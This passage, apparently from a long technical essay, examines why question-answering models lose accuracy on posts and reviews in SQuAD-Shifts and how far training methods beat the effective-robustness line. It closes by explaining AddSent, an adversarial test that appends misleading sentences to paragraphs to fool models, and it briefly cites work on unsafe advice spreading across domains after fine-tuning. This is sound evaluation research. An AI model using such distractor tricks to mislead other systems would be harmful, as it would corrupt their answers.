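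A fair test would give the model the same material the three readers had. This includes the crowdworkers' instructions, which ask for the shortest span that answers the question, and some practice questions with their reference answers, which could go in the prompt. People and the model would then answer the same newly written questions about posts and reviews.

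## Looking for the cause of the drop

People answer questions about posts and reviews almost as well as questions about Wikipedia, so something about the new questions or their text must be harder for models in particular. The new sets may contain more of the kinds of questions that models already tended to get wrong on SQuAD. A model that is better at finding dates than long phrases, for example, will score lower on a set with fewer dates and more long phrases, even if it handles the new text as well as the old. Miller and colleagues checked several properties of the questions and passages, and found that differences in the mix account for only a small part of the drop.

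### The reweighting test

The test starts from a model's F1 within each category of SQuAD questions. Let F_c be its F1 on the development-set questions in category c, p_c the share of SQuAD questions in that category, and q_c the share in the new set. The model's SQuAD score is the sum of p_c F_c over all categories. If only the mix of categories had changed, its score on the new set would be

$$\hat F=\sum_c q_c F_c$$

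In Miller and colleagues' example, half of the SQuAD answers are noun phrases and half are places. A model scores 100 on the noun phrases and 75 on the places, so its SQuAD score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 75 = 87.5. If the new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5, five points lower.

Now suppose that the model really scores 70 on the new set. The changed mix explains five of the 17.5 lost points, and the other 12.5 must come from lower scores within the categories. With F′_c for the model's F1 on category c of the new set, the whole drop is

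$$F_S-F_{S'}=\underbrace{\sum_c (p_c-q_c)F_c}_{\text{changed mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_c q_c\,(F_c-F'_c)}_{\text{lower scores within categories}}$$

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a general method for diagnosing models that get worse on new data. It makes a similar split but conditions on the model's full input instead of a category, so harder text counts as part of the changed mix. With a category as coarse as "place", harder text counts toward the second term, because a place name in a rambling review and one in an encyclopedia belong to the same category. The test can therefore rule out a change in the mix of its categories, but not harder text.

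### Answer types and sentence structure

Miller and colleagues automatically sorted the answers into SQuAD's ten types, which include dates, people, common noun phrases and verb phrases. Some types are harder than others, at least for a weak model: Rajpurkar and colleagues' 2016 logistic regression scored 72.1 F1 on dates but 31.2 on verb phrases. The New York Times set has more answers that are people's names, and Amazon has more adjective phrases, but otherwise the mixes are similar. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicts an average loss of two to three points, but the actual loss was 14.0.

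Only an enormous change in the mix of answer types could produce a drop that large. Dates make up 8.9% of SQuAD's answers, and if all of them became verb phrases, the logistic regression would lose only 3.6 points.

The next property, syntactic divergence, measures how differently a question and the sentence containing its answer are structured. To compute it, a program represents each sentence as a tree of grammatical links between words. For each anchor, a word that occurs in both sentences, the program traces the path from the anchor to the question word in one tree and to the answer in the other. It then counts the links it must insert or delete to turn one path into the other. The divergence is the smallest count for any anchor.

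Rajpurkar and colleagues illustrate a divergence of zero with the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and a sentence in which students "thronged to Wittenberg". Both paths go from "Wittenberg" up to the verb and then down to its subject, which is "who" in the question and "students" in the answer sentence. The difference between "went" and "thronged" doesn't add to the divergence, because the measure ignores vocabulary. The logistic regression's scores fell as divergence rose, while people's scores stayed steady.

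Reweighting by syntactic divergence predicts a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit, far less than the actual drop. A predicted loss is odd, because Reddit and Amazon have slightly more questions with a small divergence, which were easier for the logistic regression. Those questions may not be easier for the later neural models.

### Reasoning and passage length

Miller and colleagues labeled 192 questions from each set by hand according to the type of reasoning required, using SQuAD's original categories. The table gives the percentage of questions with each label. A question can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

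| Label | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| Several sentences | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Different sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Synonyms | 39.1 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Ambiguous | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

World knowledge here means the knowledge needed to connect the question's wording to the passage's. One SQuAD question asks which governing bodies have veto power, and the passage names the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union without calling them governing bodies. Questions that need world knowledge are more than twice as common on Reddit and Amazon as on SQuAD, but hardly more common in the New York Times set. World knowledge is the only row that clearly separates the two sets with large drops from the others.

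Even so, reweighting by reasoning type predicts almost no change in scores. That result is weak by itself, because only about 16 of the labeled SQuAD questions need world knowledge and only three are ambiguous, so a model's F1 within those categories is very uncertain. A simple bound is more convincing, since Reddit's share of world-knowledge questions is only 12 percentage points higher than SQuAD's. For that difference alone to lower a model's score by 14 points, the model would have to score about 117 points lower on world-knowledge questions than on others, which is impossible on a scale of 100. With sampling error, the true difference could be as large as 19 percentage points, but the gap in scores would still have to be about 74 points.

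Miller and colleagues ran the test twice more for passage length, grouping SQuAD passages by number of words and then by number of sentences. Neither grouping explains the drops, as expected, since they had already matched the new passages to SQuAD's length in characters.

The largest drop predicted from answer type and the drop predicted from syntactic divergence add up to about five of the 14 points lost on Reddit. The true contribution is probably smaller because the two properties overlap (an answer that is a clause often sits in a complicated sentence). But each test covered only one property, so the contribution could be larger if certain combinations are especially hard. Testing both properties together would require many more questions per category.

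### Questions on which annotators agree

A question is usually clear and simple when all the crowdworkers give it the same answer. Miller and colleagues grouped the questions in each set by how many annotators gave the same answer, and found that models' scores dropped proportionally less on questions with higher agreement.

Models lose more on questions whose answers people disagree about, but that doesn't show that disagreement causes the drop. Agreement depends partly on the type of answer, since workers rarely disagree about where a number begins and ends. It also affects scoring, because a model has three chances to match when the three reference answers differ and only one when they are identical.

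Disagreement would also have to be more common on reviews to explain the low scores there. The sizes of the hand-filtered sets allow a rough estimate. If those sets kept every question with full agreement, about 3,770 of the 7,938 questions in New Wikipedia and 4,680 of the 9,885 in Amazon had full agreement. That is 47% in both cases, yet models scored on average about 16 points lower on Amazon than on New Wikipedia.

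### Shorter questions and sentences

Most of the drop therefore occurs within the categories, where the same kind of question is harder for a model when it is about a post or a review. The reweighting tests did not cover some measurable differences. *Generative Language Models for Paragraph-Level Question Generation* (Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados, 2022) reported average lengths in characters.

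| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 59 | 58 | 51 | 45 | 43 |
| Sentence containing the answer | 179 | 184 | 169 | 116 | 111 |
| Answer | 20 | 26 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

Answers are about as long on Reddit and Amazon as on SQuAD. Learning the usual length of a SQuAD answer would therefore not mislead a model much on reviews, though crowdworkers could still choose different answer boundaries in informal prose. New Wikipedia has the longest answers, which might help explain why even careful readers lost points there, since people have more room to disagree about where a longer answer starts and ends.

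The larger the drop on a test set, the shorter its questions. The sentences containing the answers divide the sets even more sharply. They are about as long in news as in Wikipedia, but about 40% shorter in the two sets of user-written text. A short question gives a model fewer words to match against the passage, and a short sentence gives it less context around the answer. With only five sets, though, many unrelated properties could correlate with the drops by chance. Reweighting by question length would be an easy next test, because it needs only the public files and the models' existing predictions.

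### Harder text or unfamiliar text

A model may do badly on reviews because they are hard or because it has never trained on them. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) separates these causes by training a second model on the new kind of text. In the paper's example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, while a model trained on B scores 80 on B. Ten of the 15 lost points are then due to B being harder, and five to the first model's lack of training on B.

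Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on about 3,100 questions from each SQuAD-Shifts set and tested it on other questions from the same set. F1 was 61.4 on New York Times, 55.6 on New Wikipedia, 50.1 on Reddit and 45.9 on Amazon. Amazon reviews remained the hardest set even when the model had trained on them. The amount of training data doesn't explain this, because New Wikipedia had the fewest training questions.

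Lack of training on reviews is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one small model that had very little training and scored far below the leaderboard models. Another result in the same study is evidence against this conclusion. When Ushio and colleagues trained DistilBERT on questions generated by a language model, with almost four times as many questions per set on average, the best version scored 53.6 on Amazon and 54.1 on New Wikipedia, which nearly closed the gap. Reviews may just take more examples to learn. However, the question-writing model worked sentence by sentence, so it may have produced more questions for reviews because their sentences are shorter.

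Calderon and colleagues tested question answering across six topics within SQuAD 2.0, such as history and technology. The loss from moving a model to a new topic correlated at 0.86 with how much harder the new topic was for models trained on that topic. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities are measured from the same score on the old topic. The shifts were also mild, with an average loss of only 0.6 points, so these results are little evidence of what happens in a move from an encyclopedia to product reviews.

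### Vocabulary, style and shortcuts

Differences in vocabulary are an obvious possible cause. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures of the distance between two collections of text on three other language tasks, including sentiment analysis. Even simple measures based on word frequencies reliably indicated a drop in performance. In question answering, however, Calderon and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between word-frequency distance and the drop. Their topic shifts were mild and left little drop to predict, so the measure might do better on SQuAD-Shifts.

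*Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) provides more direct evidence against a simple vocabulary explanation. It compared the vocabulary of news, Amazon reviews and two kinds of scientific paper with that of text similar to the pretraining data of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. News and reviews both overlapped strongly with this text, while the scientific papers overlapped much less. If unfamiliar words were the main problem, reviews should be nearly as easy as news, at least for a model with that pretraining.

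Small changes in wording don't seem to hurt performance much either. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, also tested models on later Wikipedia edits of SQuAD passages. F1 fell for all 16 BERT-like models, but by at most 1% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. On the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the largest loss was 3.1%. They then looked at cases from SQuAD 2.0 in which an edit had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The kind of edit made no clear difference, and vandalism sometimes helped. The location of the edit mattered more, as the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the harmful cases and 71.5% of the harmless ones. The edited passages are still encyclopedia text, though.

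*Out of Style* (2025) reports much larger effects of style, but it changes the style of the questions. It tests systems that search for a passage and then answer from it. Rewriting the questions in a different style lowered F1 by 15% to 41% in one group of tests, and typing errors lowered it by roughly 5% to 21% in another. Some of that loss may come from the search step, where a misspelled name can bring up the wrong passage. SQuAD-Shifts has no search step, and its Reddit and Amazon users wrote the passages, not the questions.

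A different kind of explanation is that models learn shortcuts from SQuAD that only work on certain text. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied five of these, including choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD questions into those it could solve and those it couldn't, then compared a model's accuracy on the two groups. RoBERTa-Large trained on SQuAD lost on average 3.2% of its accuracy where a shortcut didn't work, and a copy trained on NewsQA lost 3.1%.

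Models thus seem to learn some of the same shortcuts from news questions as from Wikipedia questions, and these shortcuts work on both, so a model can do well on news without reading it carefully. Štefánik and colleagues did not test SQuAD-Shifts, so it is unknown whether the shortcuts fail more often on reviews. But a 3.2% loss is small next to the 11.9 points that BERT-Large lost on Amazon. Shortcuts could be the main cause of that drop only if several failed together, or if BERT depended on them much more than RoBERTa does.

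### Why news is easier than reviews

Miller and colleagues did not determine what causes the drop. News and Amazon questions depend on several sentences of the passage equally often (16.7%), so that requirement can't be what makes reviews harder. Pretraining on large amounts of text is not the reason either. BiDAF had none beyond its pretrained word vectors, yet it scored only 2.7 points lower on news than on New Wikipedia, but 20.3 points lower on reviews.

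BERT-Large scored about the same on the news questions as on New Wikipedia, probably in part because the news questions are easier. The human readers scored 2.6 points higher on them than on New Wikipedia, and DistilBERT, trained separately on each set, scored 5.8 points higher. BERT-Large may therefore have lost two or three points to the change of text and gained them back from easier questions. The true effect of news text would then be somewhat larger than it looks, but still far below the ten points that BERT-Large lost between New Wikipedia and Amazon.

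News and Wikipedia articles go through professional or collective editing, which posts and reviews mostly lack. Their writers use longer sentences, usually name the people and things they discuss, and explain what a stranger would not know. A reviewer who writes that "it" broke after a month leaves more for the reader to fill in, which would fit the higher share of world-knowledge questions on Reddit and Amazon. This is plausible, but none of these studies isolates the effect of style. Editors could test it by rewriting a sample of reviews as encyclopedia prose, keeping the facts, questions and answers. If models then scored as well as they do on Wikipedia, the style of the reviews would be the cause of the drop. Otherwise, the cause would be what reviews are about or what people ask about them.

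## Testing whether a training method beats the line

Researchers don't know why reviews are so much harder for models than news, so they can't design a training method to remove the cause and can only try methods and measure the results. A method beats the line if it gives positive effective robustness, meaning that its models score above the line for ordinary fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. A high score on Amazon reviews is not enough, because it may only reflect better question answering in general.

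### Training on six datasets

Miller and colleagues applied this test to systems from the MRQA 2019 shared task. Their training data came from SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, whose passages include CNN articles and web pages found through search engines. If more varied training text makes a model more robust, the MRQA systems should score above the line. The table compares their Amazon scores with the scores predicted by the probit line through AllenNLP BiDAF and BERT-Large.

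| MRQA system | SQuAD F1 | Predicted Amazon F1 | Actual Amazon F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 94.7 | 85.0 | 87.7 | +2.7 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | 93.4 | 82.2 | 82.9 | +0.7 |
| Bert-Large+Adv. Train | 88.6 | 73.2 | 76.0 | +2.8 |
| HierAtt | 87.8 | 71.9 | 75.7 | +3.8 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | 87.7 | 71.7 | 75.4 | +3.7 |

Delphi has the highest F1 of any model on both Reddit and Amazon. Delphi and one leaderboard model, XLNet-123, have the same exact-match score on SQuAD, 89.6, so they can be compared without a fitted line. On Reddit, Delphi scores 77.9 and XLNet-123 scores 73.8. On Amazon, the scores are 75.7 and 72.2. The three human readers average about 81 on Reddit and 80 on Amazon, so Delphi closes roughly half of the gap between XLNet-123 and the human readers.

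Some of Delphi's lead could be luck. XLNet-123++ is closely related to XLNet-123, yet its exact match is 3.0 points lower on Reddit and 1.9 points higher on Amazon. Differences of two or three points between similar systems are therefore normal, and Delphi's lead is only a little larger. But Delphi is ahead of both XLNet systems on both test sets, which is less likely to happen by chance.

By the two-model line, three of the weaker MRQA systems look at least as robust as Delphi. But Miller and colleagues concluded that many of the systems trained on more data gained little or nothing. The line is somewhat low in this part of the range, where ordinary leaderboard entries also score above it. On Amazon, MMIPN (88.9 on SQuAD) is 1.2 points above the line, and the DNET ensemble (86.7) is 1.9 points above. The MRQA systems have even less of an advantage on exact match. HierAtt scores 79.7 on SQuAD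 and 59.7 on Amazon, while BERT-COMPOUND, from the leaderboard, scores 80.7 and 59.9. Only BERT-Multi-Finetune, with 79.5 and 61.6, still has a visible lead.

All five systems had the same six datasets to train on, so the extra data can't by itself explain why Delphi did so well. Perhaps only a strong network benefits from the variety, or Delphi's developers used the data better. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained network, one on SQuAD alone and the other on the same number of questions drawn from all six datasets.

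### A comparison of 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues tested many more methods, evaluating over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets. They plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD's development set against its average F1 on the other 15 datasets. Their baseline is a line through the models they fully fine-tuned on SQuAD the way BERT's creators did, with a new layer to select the answer span. They drew the line on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches scores near 0 and 100 much as the probit scale does.

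| What varied | Result compared with the baseline line |
|---|---|
| Network architecture | On the line |
| Number of parameters (BERT and GPT-2) | No strong relation to distance from the line |
| Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA | No noticeable difference from updating all weights |
| RXF and FreeLB | No noticeable gain |
| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 questions, selecting a span | Close to the line |
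| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 questions, writing the answer | Above the line |
| Zero-shot use and in-context learning | Well above the line |

BERT reads the whole passage at once, GPT-2 reads from left to right, and T5 reads with one part of the network and writes with another. All three architectures lie on the same line when trained on SQuAD's questions to select a span of the passage. The networks also differ in their pretraining text, so the comparison is not fully controlled. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* likewise finds that fine-tuned language models with different pretraining text lie on one line, although image models with different pretraining data lie on different lines. The paper's guess is that the pretraining collections for language models are more alike.

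Models trained with adapters, prefix tuning or LoRA lost about as much on new text as other models with the same SQuAD score. These methods train only a small number of weights. Adapters are small new layers inserted into the network, prefix tuning learns extra vectors that go before the input, and LoRA learns a compact correction to the existing weight matrices. There was some reason to expect them to help on new text, since they leave most of what the network learned in pretraining untouched.

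RXF and FreeLB were designed to make models more robust by adding small disturbances, during training, to the vectors that represent the input words. Their failure here is not very surprising, because training on tiny changes to these vectors may not prepare a model for the differences between an encyclopedia article and a product review, which include topics, sentences and assumptions about the reader. Earlier work had not evaluated the two methods on question answering, so the result doesn't contradict the gains reported on other tasks.

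Effective robustness doesn't seem to depend much on the random choices in fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large six times with different question orders and starting weights, and its average effective robustness barely changed.

### Why the most robust models did not score highest

Zero-shot models and models with one or four worked examples in the prompt scored well above the line, meaning that they did better on the other 15 sets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best zero-shot or few-shot model scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model, and the two had about the same average on the other sets.

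A developer who wanted the most correct answers on unfamiliar text therefore had no clear reason to prefer in-context learning, except that it requires almost no labeled questions. Its effective robustness was higher because its SQuAD score was lower. The result was more encouraging for future models, because models using in-context learning would overtake the fine-tuned models on new text if someone could raise their SQuAD scores without moving them closer to the line.

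Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models to write answers, using between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD questions. Fine-tuning raised SQuAD scores but moved the models closer to the line, and effective robustness fell as the number of questions grew. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes a model too specialized in the task it trains on.

A model's effective robustness can fall while its score on new text rises. Suppose a model scores 60 on SQuAD and 50 on Amazon reviews before fine-tuning. The two-model line predicts about 37 on Amazon, so its effective robustness is 13. After fine-tuning, it scores 85 on SQuAD and 69 on Amazon, where the line predicts about 67. Its effective robustness has dropped from 13 to 2, but its score on Amazon reviews has risen by 19 points.

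Among models fine-tuned on few questions, those that wrote their answers were also more robust than those that selected a span with a new layer. The new layer has to learn from scratch what an answer's start and end look like, using only Wikipedia passages. A model that writes its answer can use abilities it gained from pretraining on many kinds of text. Awadalla and colleagues suggest similarly that writing the answer preserves some of the robustness of zero-shot use, but they did not test this explanation separately.

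### What applies to SQuAD-Shifts

Most of these results are averages over 15 datasets, only four of which are from SQuAD-Shifts. A method that gained 5.5 points on each of the 11 MRQA sets and nothing on SQuAD-Shifts would show an average gain of about four points. Such a method might have helped with exam questions or long web pages but not with reviews.

Awadalla and colleagues report that the trends on most individual sets resemble the average. One exception is New Wikipedia, where all the models score almost the same as on SQuAD, so no method can stand out. The leaderboard models likewise dropped only 1.5 points there. Because the trends on Reddit, Amazon and New York Times resemble the average, zero-shot models and in-context learning probably lie above the line on those sets too.

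The average across datasets can mislead, so a developer who cares about one kind of text needs results on that text. Among zero-shot and in-context models, only GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT had an advantage on SearchQA, an MRQA set of quiz-show questions with passages from Google searches. Fine-tuned models improved quickly on DROP's questions about quantities once their SQuAD scores passed 70, so one straight line fits their results badly.

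The experiments with in-context learning also cut each test passage to 200 tokens, probably to fit the worked examples into the prompt. Passages in several of the MRQA sets are much longer than that, so the truncation may have removed many of the answers. This would make in-context learning look less robust on average than it is. Truncation should matter much less for SQuAD-Shifts, whose passages match SQuAD's in length.

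### Learning from fewer examples

One explanation for the zero-shot results is that a model with little or no training on SQuAD has had less chance to learn patterns that work only on SQuAD. If so, models that need fewer training questions to reach a given SQuAD score should also do better on new text. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on 14 datasets from three tasks, including all four SQuAD-Shifts sets.

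Two models rarely have exactly the same SQuAD score, so Liu and colleagues trained each network on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to estimate its score on new text at any given SQuAD score. They could then compare a large network trained on few questions with a small network trained on many.

Among BERT models with two to 24 layers, larger ones needed fewer training questions to reach a given SQuAD score, but their average score on new text was no higher at that point. Among RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of text, more pretraining also reduced the number of questions needed without changing average robustness in question answering. There were exceptions on individual test sets, such as the biomedical questions in BioASQ, where models with more pretraining scored higher than expected from their SQuAD scores.

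In sentiment analysis, by contrast, larger models were more robust on average. But when Liu and colleagues trained models on single sentences from movie reviews and tested them on whole reviews, larger models were less robust. They attribute this to length, since a larger network trained only on short texts is no better at handling long ones. Length should not have this effect on SQuAD-Shifts, because its passages match SQuAD's in length. Still, a method that improves robustness on average can reduce it on a particular test set.

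These results are consistent with the finding by Awadalla and colleagues that size alone does not move fine-tuned models off the line. They don't test the claim about zero-shot use, because BERT is poorly suited to answering extractive questions from a prompt. Liu and colleagues compared prompting with ordinary fine-tuning on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning with a prompt made BERT more robust on average when there were few training examples, but the advantage disappeared at about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using no examples gave no further benefit. The comparison of pretraining amounts also stops at 1 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. The study includes one much larger model with far more pretraining, OpenAI's text-davinci-001, but only on the other two tasks, so it can't show how the large and varied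 pretraining datasets behind today's models affect robustness in question answering.

### What "in-distribution" means for a general model

SQuAD's test set is in-distribution for models trained on SQuAD's questions, such as BERT, but not for zero-shot models. Awadalla and colleagues note this exception but still plot SQuAD performance on the horizontal axis for all models. Being above the line therefore means something different for a zero-shot model than for one trained on SQuAD.

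Suppose two models both score 80 on SQuAD. The first trained on SQuAD and gets 10 of its points from patterns that hold only there, such as where SQuAD's crowdworkers tend to begin and end an answer. The second doesn't use such patterns. On new text of equal difficulty, the first scores 70 and the second 80. The second model has an effective robustness of 10 points because it is the better general reader, which the equal SQuAD scores don't show. It hasn't handled a change better, since its score never depended on the patterns missing from the new text.

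The second, zero-shot model is still the better choice for the new text if only these two are available. But its position above the line is weak evidence that zero-shot use protects a model from distribution shift, because it may be there only because it got no boost on SQuAD.

The term is also unclear for models between these extremes. In-context learning puts one or four SQuAD questions in the prompt, which shows the model the form of an answer but not much about Wikipedia. Delphi trained on five of the 11 MRQA sets in Awadalla and colleagues' average, so those five would be in-distribution for Delphi and out-of-distribution for BERT-Large. Developers fine-tune current chat models on large mixtures of tasks, which may include SQuAD itself, so a model tested "zero-shot", with no examples in the prompt, may still have trained on the task.

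For general models, comparing the test sets directly would be more informative. A researcher could test one model on questions about Wikipedia articles, news, posts and reviews, all written after its training data ends to avoid contamination, and measure how much its score falls from one kind of text to another. People lose only 0.3 F1 points between New Wikipedia and Amazon. A general model with a similarly small loss would be about as robust to this change as people are, regardless of its distance from a line fitted to BERT and BiDAF.

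### Long answers and F1

A fine-tuned BERT model copies a span from the passage, while a general model may reply in a full sentence. In the Kennedy passage, the reference answer to the question about the family's sport is "baseball". A model might write, "The writer's family could almost fill a baseball team." After the scoring program removes "the" and "a", this answer has seven words, of which one matches. Precision is 1/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 25, although the answer is correct. In general, if an answer of m words contains all n words of the reference answer, its score is

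$$\mathrm{F1}=100\cdot\frac{2n}{m+n}$$

A correct 100-word explanation would score 2. Awadalla and colleagues limited generated answers to 20 tokens, which reduces the penalty for long answers but still allows a full sentence.

Long answers lower a model's F1 on every set, but they can also make it appear to have a large effective robustness when it has none. Suppose a general model reads exactly as well as BERT-Large and would score 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon if it gave short answers. These scores put it on the two-model line, so its effective robustness is zero. If long answers reduce its F1 by a quarter on each set, its scores fall to 69.5 and 60.6. For a SQuAD score of 69.5, the line predicts an Amazon score of 46.8, so the longer answers alone have raised the model's effective robustness to almost 14 points.

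The line predicts that a model scoring 69.5 on SQuAD will lose many points on reviews, as models that are poor at reading comprehension do. The general model instead scores low because it answers in sentences. Reference answers are about as long on Reddit and Amazon as on SQuAD, so this habit would reduce its F1 by a similar proportion on all three.

Part of the advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found for zero-shot models might therefore come from the form of their answers. This could also contribute to the decline with more fine-tuning, since a model that learns to give short answers would lose this false robustness while its scores rose on every set. But the form of the answers is unlikely to explain everything. In-context learning already gives the model worked examples of how short an answer should be, and 16 training questions are probably enough to teach most of this, yet effective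 robustness kept falling up to 1,024 questions. Researchers could measure the effect by having people judge the answers, or by repeating the comparison with prompts that produce equally short answers from every model.

### Current language models on SQuAD-Shifts

A recent experiment on SQuAD-Shifts appears in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about how bad behavior spreads in language models, such as when a model trained to give unsafe medical advice also starts to give unsafe advice about home repairs. The paper found that the rates of unsafe answers in two domains follow a straight line on the probit scale, as question-answering scores do. Training with LoRA or changing the weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, hardly changed the slope. Training only a few layers did change it, and the slope was steeper for layers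 near the input than for layers near the output.

To see whether the pattern holds for an ordinary task, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers, on 2,048 SQuAD questions, updating only three consecutive layers in each run. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so that some runs barely changed the model and others changed it a lot. They measured F1 on SQuAD's development set, SQuAD-Shifts and XQuAD. On the probit scale, 16 of the 22 fitted lines had an R² of at least 0.9, and the slope fell almost steadily from early to late layers.

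A steep slope can be good for question answering, because gains on SQuAD carry over more fully to other text, whereas a shallow slope is good for unsafe advice because the bad behavior spreads less. Runs with the lowest learning rate barely change the model, so the lines for the different groups of layers should all pass near the original model's scores. Above that point, a steeper line means a higher score on the new text for the same SQuAD score. If the result holds up, training early layers would be one of the few fine-tuning choices known to affect robustness, unlike the adapters and LoRA that Awadalla and colleagues tested.

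One reason for caution is that Mukherjee and colleagues used only 256 questions from each set. The 95% confidence intervals on all 7,938 New Wikipedia questions average ±0.6 F1. With 256 questions, they would be √(7,938/256) ≈ 5.6 times as wide, or about ±3.3 points, which is more than Delphi's margin above the line on Amazon. The error partly cancels when every run answers the same questions, so the slopes may be more reliable than any single score.

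The R² values are also high partly because of the range of learning rates, since runs that barely train, train well or damage the model will have very different SQuAD scores. The 22 fits include XQuAD, which changes the language, so not all of them are evidence about different kinds of source text.

Answer length is another problem. The model could write up to 512 tokens, and a chat model not trained on SQuAD may well start out giving long answers. Much of the improvement during fine-tuning could then come from learning to answer briefly, which would raise F1 on all the test sets at once and produce a good straight line even if the model read no better. Training different layers might affect how well this brevity transfers. That would be useful to know, but it would not show that the model understands reviews better.

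The experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that layer depth made little difference to another behavior, excessive agreement with the user. Qwen2.5-14B is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Testing those models on freshly written questions would show how much their performance drops on posts and reviews, which this experiment can't estimate even roughly.

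Published SQuAD results for other language models are often hard to place on the old lines. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports accuracy on SQuAD instead of F1. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 77.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter version scores 82.7%. The gap is less than six points, compared with more than 15 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the same models score 65.3% and 80.7%. Models of this kind may therefore score too close together on SQuAD for researchers to fit a reliable line, even if they score them all in the same way.

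Another approach is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on the test inputs without using the reference answers. It suits the problem well, because a developer who wants to search reviews usually has plenty of reviews but few labeled questions about them. For SQuAD, *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) prompts the model for only the exact span, which should prevent most long answers. However, it uses only the first crowdworker's answer as the target. Scores against a single answer would be lower than official SQuAD scores, so they would not be comparable with the lines from 2020 either.

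To test such a method against a line, researchers would have to adapt the model to SQuAD passages before measuring its SQuAD score and to Amazon reviews before measuring its Amazon score. If they adapted it only to reviews, a general benefit of the extra training would look like robustness to the change of text. They would also need a baseline of unadapted models of the same kind, tested with the same prompt and number of reference answers.

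## How adversarially built test sets differ

SQuAD-Shifts takes its text from different sources but keeps SQuAD's way of writing questions. AddSent keeps SQuAD's own Wikipedia paragraphs and questions, and adds one misleading sentence to each paragraph. Both lower models' scores by a lot, but the models that hold up well on one often don't on the other. Some of the models that best resist AddSent do worse relative to other models on the posts and reviews in SQuAD-Shifts.

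### How AddSent misleads a model

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, illustrate the method with a paragraph from SQuAD's article on Super Bowl 50. According to the paragraph, Peyton Manning was the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, at 39, and the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, an ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies that answer jointly) correctly returns "John Elway". When Jia and Liang add the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the paragraph, the ensemble returns "Jeff Dean" instead.

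To make such a sentence, a program first alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that have similar word vectors. Here 38 became 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV. The program then takes a fake answer of the same type as the correct one from a fixed list of 26. If the correct answer is a person, the fake answer is always Jeff Dean. Finally, the program uses about 50 handwritten rules to turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.

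The result is often clumsy, so five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. The jersey number probably comes from this step, since the altered question would have referred to a quarterback who "was 37".

Elway remains the right answer because the new sentence is about a different number and a different game. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning.

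The crowdworkers leave up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries each of them on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, while AddOneSent picks one at random without consulting the model. Let s_kj be the model's F1 on question k, from 0 to 1, when the paragraph ends with sentence j, and let r_k be the randomly chosen sentence. Then

$$\mathrm{AddSent}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{j}\,s_{kj},\qquad \mathrm{AddOneSent}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_{k r_k}$$

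If a model answers correctly with four of the five sentences and gets no credit with the fifth, it scores 0 on that question under AddSent and 80 on average under AddOneSent.

### How people and early models scored

Jia and Liang used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. To measure human performance, they had three crowdworkers answer each question and scored the majority answer. The table shows F1 scores.

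| | Original paragraphs | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
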